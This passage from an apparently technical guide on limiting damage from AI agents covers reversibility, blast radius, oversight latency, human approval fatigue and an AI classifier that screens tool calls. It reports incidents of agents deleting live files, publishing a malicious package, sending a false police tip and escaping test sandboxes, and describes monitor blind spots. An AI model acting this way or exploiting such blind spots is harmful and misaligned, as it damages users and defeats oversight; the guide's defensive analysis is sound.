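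The score also hides important differences. A score of 0.81 could describe a perfect reversal that the author is only fairly sure of, or a certain reversal that loses 19% of the value. Because only the weakest step counts, canceling 50 orders scores the same as canceling one. The score therefore can't replace the inventory's per-run limits.

### Why a better score isn't prevented harm

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six small or mid-sized models. For each of the 18 combinations of model and domain, they attempted 150 runs with the program and 150 without it. They measured task reward, which reflects how well an agent completes the benchmark's tasks.

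With POLAR, average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two, which had scored highest without POLAR, did worse. In retail, five of the six models did worse, by up to 0.24.

Task reward is a poor measure of safety because it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm. When a customer asks to return a delivered item and the program blocks the return as irreversible, the reward falls although nobody was in danger. Returns and exchanges of delivered items were among the calls the program blocked most often. Reward can also rise just because an agent blocked from changing a booking has no chance to make a wrong change. Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the tests can't show how many mistakes the program prevented.

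One comparison suggests that searching for a way to undo each action may have contributed little. A version that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change, because the airline's list contained none. Reward rose by 0.087 with this version and by 0.080 with the full one. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the full version's scoring did no measurably better than blocking almost every change.

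The retail results also suggest a mismatch between labeling an action irreversible and blocking it. A customer may want a return even though it can't be undone, so low reversibility is a better reason to check the customer's wishes than to refuse. POLAR has a mode that requests consent instead of blocking, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted.

### What no label can settle

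Whether an action can be undone depends partly on what happens after the agent acts, such as whether anyone outside sees the result. A wrong price on the shop's website meets the third requirement for R1 only if the agent corrects it before any customer sees it. The shop can't reverse what outsiders do in the meantime, so the only general remedy Trofimov and Novikov offer is to control who can see an effect before it is final. For example, the shop could hold a new price in a preview until someone has checked it.

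Restoring an earlier version can also erase later changes by other people. Suppose an agent spoils a product description at 10:00, a colleague corrects the price in the same file at 10:20, and at 11:00 someone restores the version from 9:59. In planning terms the reversal is perfect, because the file is back in its original state, but the colleague's correction is lost. Undoing the mistake without losing later work means removing only the agent's change, which is harder and sometimes impossible if the agent and the colleague changed the same line.

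Other work can also depend on a change without modifying what was changed. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, one part of an agent's workflow reserves a meeting room, and another sends invitations that name the room. When the first part fails and cancels the reservation, the guests still have invitations to a room that is no longer booked. A label on the reservation tool could correctly mark reservations as easy to cancel without accounting for the invitations.

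The right label also depends on who has the authority to restore the earlier state. The same deletion could be R1 for a database administrator with a backup and R3 for a support agent that has to ask the administrator for help. Some actions also remove the authority needed to undo them. If an agent changes the access settings on a folder and locks out its own account, it can't change them back, even if the reverse step is simple. A rating copied from a public registry doesn't reflect a team's own permissions, so the team has to record whose authority the rating assumes and test that the account can restore the old state.

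## How much damage can occur before anyone stops it?

A reversibility label describes a single action, but an agent can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone checks. An employee can correct one wrong address in the shop's order database in a minute. If the agent changes 5,000 addresses, employees first have to find the wrong ones, and some parcels will ship in the meantime. The inventory therefore also needs estimates of blast radius and oversight latency, which are easier to make if the team breaks each into parts.

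### Reach, rate and spread

Blast radius depends on everything the agent's credentials allow it to change (reach), how many changes it can make per second (rate), and what each change sets off in other systems (spread).

How much damage an agent can do depends on its access, which can extend far beyond its task. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that was only supposed to help with a test. It evidently had permission to delete everything in the developer's home directory.

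Someone deleting folders by hand can notice a mistake before deleting the next one, but a script doesn't pause between folders. Running several agents at once raises the rate of actions further, so ten agents that each issue one refund a minute will together issue ten.

Counting tool calls can badly understate how fast an agent does damage. The agent-written script that deleted 48,000 live files in September 2026 could remove thousands in a single call. A team should instead count what it could lose, such as files, customers or euros.

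Damage can keep spreading after the agent has finished. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had published on PyPI. Anthropic writes that PyPI's own security systems removed it. The spread can also give an agent access to more systems. One of the systems that ran the package leaked credentials that gave the model access to a company's database.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

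Oversight latency also has three parts: the time until a person or a monitoring program notices a problem, the time to decide what to do, and the time until the actions stop.

People can be slow to notice a wrong action because many wrong actions produce no error message. To the payment provider, a refund to the wrong customer looks the same as a correct one. Reviewing a sample of the agent's work can catch a mistake only if the sample includes it. A team that reads one transcript in 20 has a 95% chance of missing any particular one. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

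Damage can continue after an alarm goes off if people dismiss the warning. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its models' training exercises, such as tasks a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, new problems were also appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. These warnings concerned training exercises, but alerts about live actions, such as a shop's refunds, could pile up in the same way.

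Stopping the agent may not stop its work. Closing the chat window doesn't necessarily end a script already running, and a newsletter service can keep sending the messages in its queue. Canceling the agent's access token can also take time, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has canceled it.

### Damage before a stop

Two simple relations connect these quantities. Both are this reference's own planning aids, not established results. The first sets an upper limit on the damage:

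**Damage before a stop ≤ the smaller of reach and (rate × oversight latency)**

Here damage means the number of changes the agent makes directly, such as files deleted. Any effects that spread from those changes are additional. The rate of changes should be the highest the agent can sustain, since an average hides bursts.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an agent that deleted about 466 files a second on average. Even if someone had noticed the problem and stopped the script within 20 seconds, which would be very fast, it would already have deleted about 9,300 files at that rate. If the computer had allowed only ten deletions a minute, evenly spaced, the script would have deleted three or four files in that time.

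The relation also shows when a faster response is worth paying for. The rates and response times in this table are invented, but a real shop could measure its own:

| Mistake | Reach | Highest rate | Time to stop | Rate × latency | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong newsletter | 50,000 customers | 50 a second | 10 minutes | 30,000 | 30,000 emails |
| Wrong refunds | 1,200 refundable orders | 1 a second | 2 hours | 7,200 | 1,200 refunds |
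| Deletion of the customer database | 50,000 records | All at once | Any | No useful limit | 50,000 records |

Halving the response time for the newsletter would halve the maximum number of emails the agent could send before being stopped, to 15,000. Cutting the response time for refunds from two hours to one wouldn't help, because the agent can refund all 1,200 orders in 20 minutes at one a second. The shop would have to respond in less than 20 minutes, slow the refunds, or limit how many orders the agent can refund. A single command can delete the database, so no response is fast enough. The shop has to prevent that command from running or keep a backup that the agent can't delete.

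### Recovery before the window closes

The second relation concerns repair:

**An action is recoverable in practice only if noticing + deciding + repairing take less time than the undo window**

The undo window usually starts when the agent acts, not when someone discovers the mistake, so a team can work out in advance how often it needs to check. If a host keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the team needs two hours to decide what to do and four to restore the data, someone has to notice the deletion within 42 hours. Daily checks would be enough, but checking only on working days would leave a 63-hour gap between Friday at 6 p.m. and Monday at 9 a.m.

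Some deadlines for undoing an action apply only to starting the process. A customer who disputes a card payment has to file the claim in time, but the bank can take weeks to decide it. Gmail's Undo Send, by contrast, allows at most 30 seconds, so it helps only someone who is already looking at the screen.

### How long agents work without a person

A team estimating its own latency needs to know how closely people watch their agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, used data from interactive Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's API.

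In the API sample, 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample. If they occurred independently and at the same rate everywhere, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^100). But they probably cluster in jobs such as customer service, with many runs containing none and others containing dozens.

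People were somewhat involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

In the Claude Code data, a turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

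At the speed of the September deletion, an agent could delete about 21,000 files in 45 seconds, and a user who checks only after it finishes would be too late to stop it.

As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions but interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action.

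Human supervision limits the damage only when the harm builds up over several steps. Someone watching an agent edit 200 product descriptions can stop it after the third bad one, but even a person watching closely can't react in time to stop a single call that deletes a database.

The study also doesn't establish that users interrupt dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the listed reasons specifically concerned danger, although some corrections may have prevented harm. The study didn't report how quickly people noticed a mistake.

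Its figures have several other limitations:

- Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. They could check the method only on internal data. There, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper estimate.
- The researchers saw each API call in isolation. They could not detect a run in which 40 individually reasonable refunds added up to a large loss, and they could miss a person who reviewed the results later.
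- Some of the riskiest calls appeared to be security evaluations, not live actions.
- Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample, and nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering.
- The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Newer models can work for much longer, so the turn lengths may already be out of date.

### Months to discovery

The study covers people who were mostly sitting at their computers with the agent. When nobody is waiting for the result, noticing can take months, as it did in several of Anthropic's own tests in 2026:

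| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |
| First three intrusions during hacking exercises | April at the earliest | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 |

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days after Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police were notified nine days later, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). If an agent's wrong payment had gone unnoticed for 72 days, the eight-week period for reversing an authorized European direct debit would have ended 16 days earlier, but a card dispute with a 120-day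 limit would still have been possible.

Anthropic looked for the intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs, found signs of internet access, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. The next day it identified three incidents, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organizations it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions either.

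The review relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, and the January intrusion among them, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

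The runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so even an alarm that took an hour to reach someone would have left time to stop much of what followed.

These delays may not be typical. They come from internal tests, where no customer was waiting for a result, and they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered. A shop would hear about some mistakes much sooner, such as a missing parcel, because the customer will complain, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund probably won't report it.

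### Controls that limit the damage

Four common controls reduce different parts of the problem:

| Control | What it reduces | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Reach | Misuse of the access the job requires |
| Rate limit | Rate | One large action |
| Spending cap | Reach, measured in money | Losses below the cap and harm that costs no money |
| Stop control | The time needed to stop | Damage before someone notices and decides |

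A narrow credential can limit which operations the agent may perform, on which records and for how long. For each conversation, the shop could issue a token that covers only that customer's orders and expires when the conversation ends. An injected instruction could still cause a wrong refund, but to one customer instead of 50,000.

Anthropic reports similar changes to its systems, most of them made before the July disclosures. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to customer data or the files that contain its models, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing connections by default. Such limits work even if nobody notices that an agent has gone wrong. But they take effort to maintain, since someone has to grant new access whenever the agent's job changes.

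Many rate limits allow a short burst before they slow the agent down. The most actions that can pass in a given time is then:

**burst allowance + permitted rate × time**

If the limit is ten deletions a minute with an initial burst of ten, up to 13 deletions can pass in 20 seconds, instead of the three or four allowed without the burst. In the September case, a limit on tool calls would not have slowed the script, but a limit in the file system would have. If the shop limits each agent separately, starting ten agents multiplies the permitted rate by ten, so it is safer to set one limit for the account they share.

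A strict rate limit can make legitimate work impractical. In the September case, the agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 files from an old test copy, which would have taken about 12 hours at ten a minute. A limit on total deletions would have suited this task better. If the agent had needed permission to delete more than 7,500 files, the script would have stopped before deleting most of the live files, though it might still have deleted thousands of them.

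Spending caps apply the same idea to money. Suppose the shop allows its agent to refund at most 2,000 euros a day. If the agent starts issuing wrong refunds on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, it can use four daily allowances and lose 8,000 euros. With a cap that resets every day, losses can keep growing until someone notices the problem. If a person had to renew the allowance after it ran out, the loss would stop at 2,000 euros.

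The payment software that enforces the cap should set the money aside before it approves each refund. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against the same remaining 500 euros and approve both, even if together they exceed it.

A stop control should block new tool calls, end any programs the agent has started, disable its credentials and cancel whatever is waiting in other systems' queues. It can also be triggered automatically. In August 2026 Anthropic described a program for its evaluations that watches for attempts to escape the test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. When the detection is correct, this avoids the delay of waiting for a person to act, but a false alarm ends a legitimate task.

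The agent also needs a way to stop its own run. In the January intrusion, the model could not abort its task. A tool that ends the run and reports the reason might have prevented the intrusion.

A team can measure its stopping time by having an agent make harmless changes to dummy records in a loop. Someone then presses the stop button and counts how many more changes arrive.

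## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

A stop control helps only after an agent has started doing damage, whereas confirmation is meant to prevent it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent works. How well confirmation protects people depends on the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

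### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode an AI classifier, instead of the user, reviews the agent's tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

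The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
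| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, even lower than their overall rate, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming to people too. Using both gates together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw a dangerous command that late or whether it chose the timing at random. If less careful testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

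### Why the experiment may mislead

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. It doesn't list the commands, and choosing ones that suited the classifier's rules would have raised the classifier's score. It also doesn't report how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Both omissions make the classifier's 89% less reliable than the human 13.6%, which would be misleading mainly if the commands were less obviously dangerous than Anthropic says.

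A more serious problem with the human figure is that the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Approving a deletion in a disposable environment can be reasonable. Developers would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own work, so 13.6% may be too low for them. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The artificial environment was the same early and late in a session, so it doesn't explain the drop from 17% to 5%.

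Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

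These users had their own work at stake, which partly answers the objection about the testers. However, people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work from people who kept manual approval, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of what caused the difference than the experiment is.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment didn't test this kind of review, in which the reviewer knows that a request is unusual and sets aside time to examine it.

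### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through without reading. But the approval rate would also be high if most requests were safe. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them and someone who never reads them would approve 100%, so the rate is weak evidence of whether people read the prompts. This problem doesn't affect the experiment, where every tester saw a dangerous request.

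Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but this doesn't show that they notice danger in plans. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or does too much at once.

Stronger evidence of fatigue comes from people who stop the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Some of these users may work in sandboxes, where approval adds little. Others are presumably tired of the prompts, like many of the users in the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

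### What practitioners say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

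People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The respondents were also volunteers, many from online communities about software and AI agents, and may hold stronger views on permissions than most users.

About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing limited attention this way makes sense only if people can recognize danger at a glance, and they often can't. For example, the Prisma command that reportedly wiped a live database in July 2026 had a name that suggested a harmless comparison.

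Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A developer who clicks "allow" 40 times while rushing to meet a deadline hasn't necessarily decided that the next such request should run automatically. Software that learned permissions from those clicks would permanently allow actions the developer had approved without paying attention.

### Fatigue over months, and the cost of asking too often

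Some evidence suggests that reviewers pay less attention over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

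The agents may have been writing better code by the end, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out. Reviewing a code change also takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the study supports the idea of habituation but doesn't show how quickly it sets in for prompts.

A gate that asks for approval more often can be less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached this conclusion with a model of a tiring reviewer, not a study of people. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. If a person must approve all 200 and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% after that, the expected number caught is 0.17 +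 3 × 0.05 = 0.32. If the harness instead asks only about the 20 actions that look riskiest, and these include three of the four dangerous ones, the expected number caught is 3 × 0.17 = 0.51.

The second gate lets one dangerous action run without asking but still stops more of them on average than the first. With either gate, though, at least three of the four dangerous actions are likely to run, so asking less often doesn't make a person reliable at catching them.

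Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Rules that people write in advance

Letting people set rules before the agent starts is one way to reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

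The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The model had approved the other eight.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They then decided on whatever their rules sent back to them.

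People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, those who had a model's help blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the gap between those who approved every action and those who wrote rules was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Every action involving private data was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never".

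The rule-writers saw fewer requests than the first group, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but approved a larger share of the overreaching ones. Yan's data don't show why, though writing rules may have made this group feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so users' confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it works.

An action can overreach without being dangerous, so participants may have approved some of the seven deliberately. One added $12 of travel insurance, which some people would welcome, and another was a call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved. Refusing was also easier than in Anthropic's experiment. Participants only had to decide on requests, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests went too far. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw a single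 dangerous command. These conditions probably explain much of the difference between catching about 60% and catching 14%.

### Permissions with limits

Another approach is to offer a limited permission when a request appears. Many harnesses offer "Always Allow" for a whole tool, so a user who chooses it for one file search also approves every later search, including one for passwords. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, software that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and offers narrower choices. For example, a user can always allow searches within a sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

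Sixteen people completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary interface. Before the study, three of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. The lasting permissions in ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run without another request. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

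This is good evidence that people will accept limits when the software suggests them, though it comes from a very small group. ConLeash may have succeeded where Yan's rules failed because its users saw a real request and could choose a boundary to fit it, while Yan's participants had to choose a single rule for all spending or all deletions. But the two studies used different people and tasks, and ConLeash's main results cover people's choices and ratings, not the share of dangerous requests they refused.

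### Why keep a person involved?

Wang and colleagues argue against leaving every decision to software, which a team might consider with miss rates this high. Their best argument is that some decisions depend on facts that only the user has. If a customer asks the shop's agent for "a refund on my last order" and has just placed two orders, no model can tell from those words alone which one the customer means. They also point out that an attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to mislead a model that checks it.

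They add that none of the 21 systems they reviewed relied on a model alone to judge whether actions were safe. That argument has weakened since Anthropic made its classifier the default, but the point about missing facts has not, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. That point suggests asking people mainly what they want, and relying on them less to spot a dangerous command among dozens of safe ones.

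### What researchers have tested in confirmation requests

The wording of an approval request can change how many dangerous actions people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for these requests. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. After reading a planted instruction, the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

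Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
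| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have had no effect. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement.

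Even with the best design, reviewers missed about a quarter of the unsafe requests, under conditions that favored them. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a share real users will rarely see. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main problem when violations are rare.

Better requests also take longer to read. The fourth design took about 17 seconds more per decision than the first, or about 28 minutes more over 100 requests. A team can reasonably ask for that much attention only if it rarely requests approval.

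Interrupting people can help them notice risks, but mainly when they can easily check what the agent has done. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who saw a fixed disclaimer noticed a risk, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a persistent reminder and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert. In a task with search results, the share rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In an email task, where checking took more work, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

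People who missed the attack also often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that their redesigned display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

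The timing of requests also affects convenience. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. A few well-placed checks along the way cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. People could repair these mistakes by redoing steps, so the study supports checking partway through long tasks but doesn't measure whether people would stop an irreversible action.

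### What researchers have only proposed

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund the wrong amount. A poor request would show `refund("48213", 500)` and two buttons. A better one might read:

> Refund 500 euros to Anna Berg for order 48213. The order cost 90 euros. After this payment, the shop can get the money back only if she returns it.

Like the designs Hossain and colleagues tested, the first two sentences show the effect, the recipient and a fact that helps the reviewer judge the amount. The harness should take these facts from the tool call and the order database, since an agent that has misread the order may also describe it wrongly.

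None of these studies tested the last sentence, about whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues propose showing this because their interviewees said it affects their decisions. It could direct attention to the right requests, but a mistaken "can be undone" could reassure someone into approving a permanent deletion.

Asking people to approve a plan instead of each step is also largely untested as a safeguard against dangerous actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they find the harmful steps. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent can depart from it, so the harness would have to compare each later action with the plan.

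Refusals also need a clearer scope. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. In the shop, "don't refund this order" should also stop the agent from sending the same customer a gift card of equal value.

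Finally, a team can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and watching for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same. The shop could occasionally insert a fake request for an obviously wrong refund, making sure the payment software never receives it. This would repeat Anthropic's experiment with the shop's own staff and requests.

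A team that tests its staff by planting dangerous requests needs to plant many before it can trust the result. If staff catch all of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If they catch all of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Staff who know about the test may also read more carefully while it lasts, so the team would have to keep planting requests to learn whether they stay careful.

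## Can an automated check replace the person?

Software doesn't lose concentration after 50 requests, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an AI classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But a gate also has to establish whether the user wanted a particular action, and software often has less information about that than the person it replaces. The classifier in that experiment is part of Claude Code's auto mode, the best-documented check of this kind.

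### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers, according to Anthropic:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with Git.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

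The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on a call without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it checks it again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the call is blocked.

Anthropic published these error rates around the launch in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
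|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 250 harmless calls, the filter alone would block about 21 and the full check about one. But the full check misses more of the calls it should block, because its reasoning stage clears some that the filter had rightly flagged.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may miss more often.

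### What the classifier receives

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. An agent's explanation could persuade the classifier to approve a bad call, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly agreed to it. Tool results can contain planted instructions, so leaving them out protects the classifier from prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

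Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design leaves the classifier without some facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the list of jobs, the classifier receives the number of the job the agent picked but not the name of the job's owner. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. Because this fact doesn't come from the agent, the agent can't misreport it.

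### Rules, consent and repeated blocks

The classifier applies rules written in ordinary language. Some cover destruction, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or replacing a project's history on a server. Others cover trust boundaries, such as running code from an unknown source, searching for passwords, or sending data to a service the user never named. Further rules cover weakening security and bypassing other people's review. By default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the servers already linked to the project as trusted, so a company has to list any other systems it trusts.

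Anthropic's configuration guide gives the order in which the rules apply:

| Kind of rule | Can the user's consent override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
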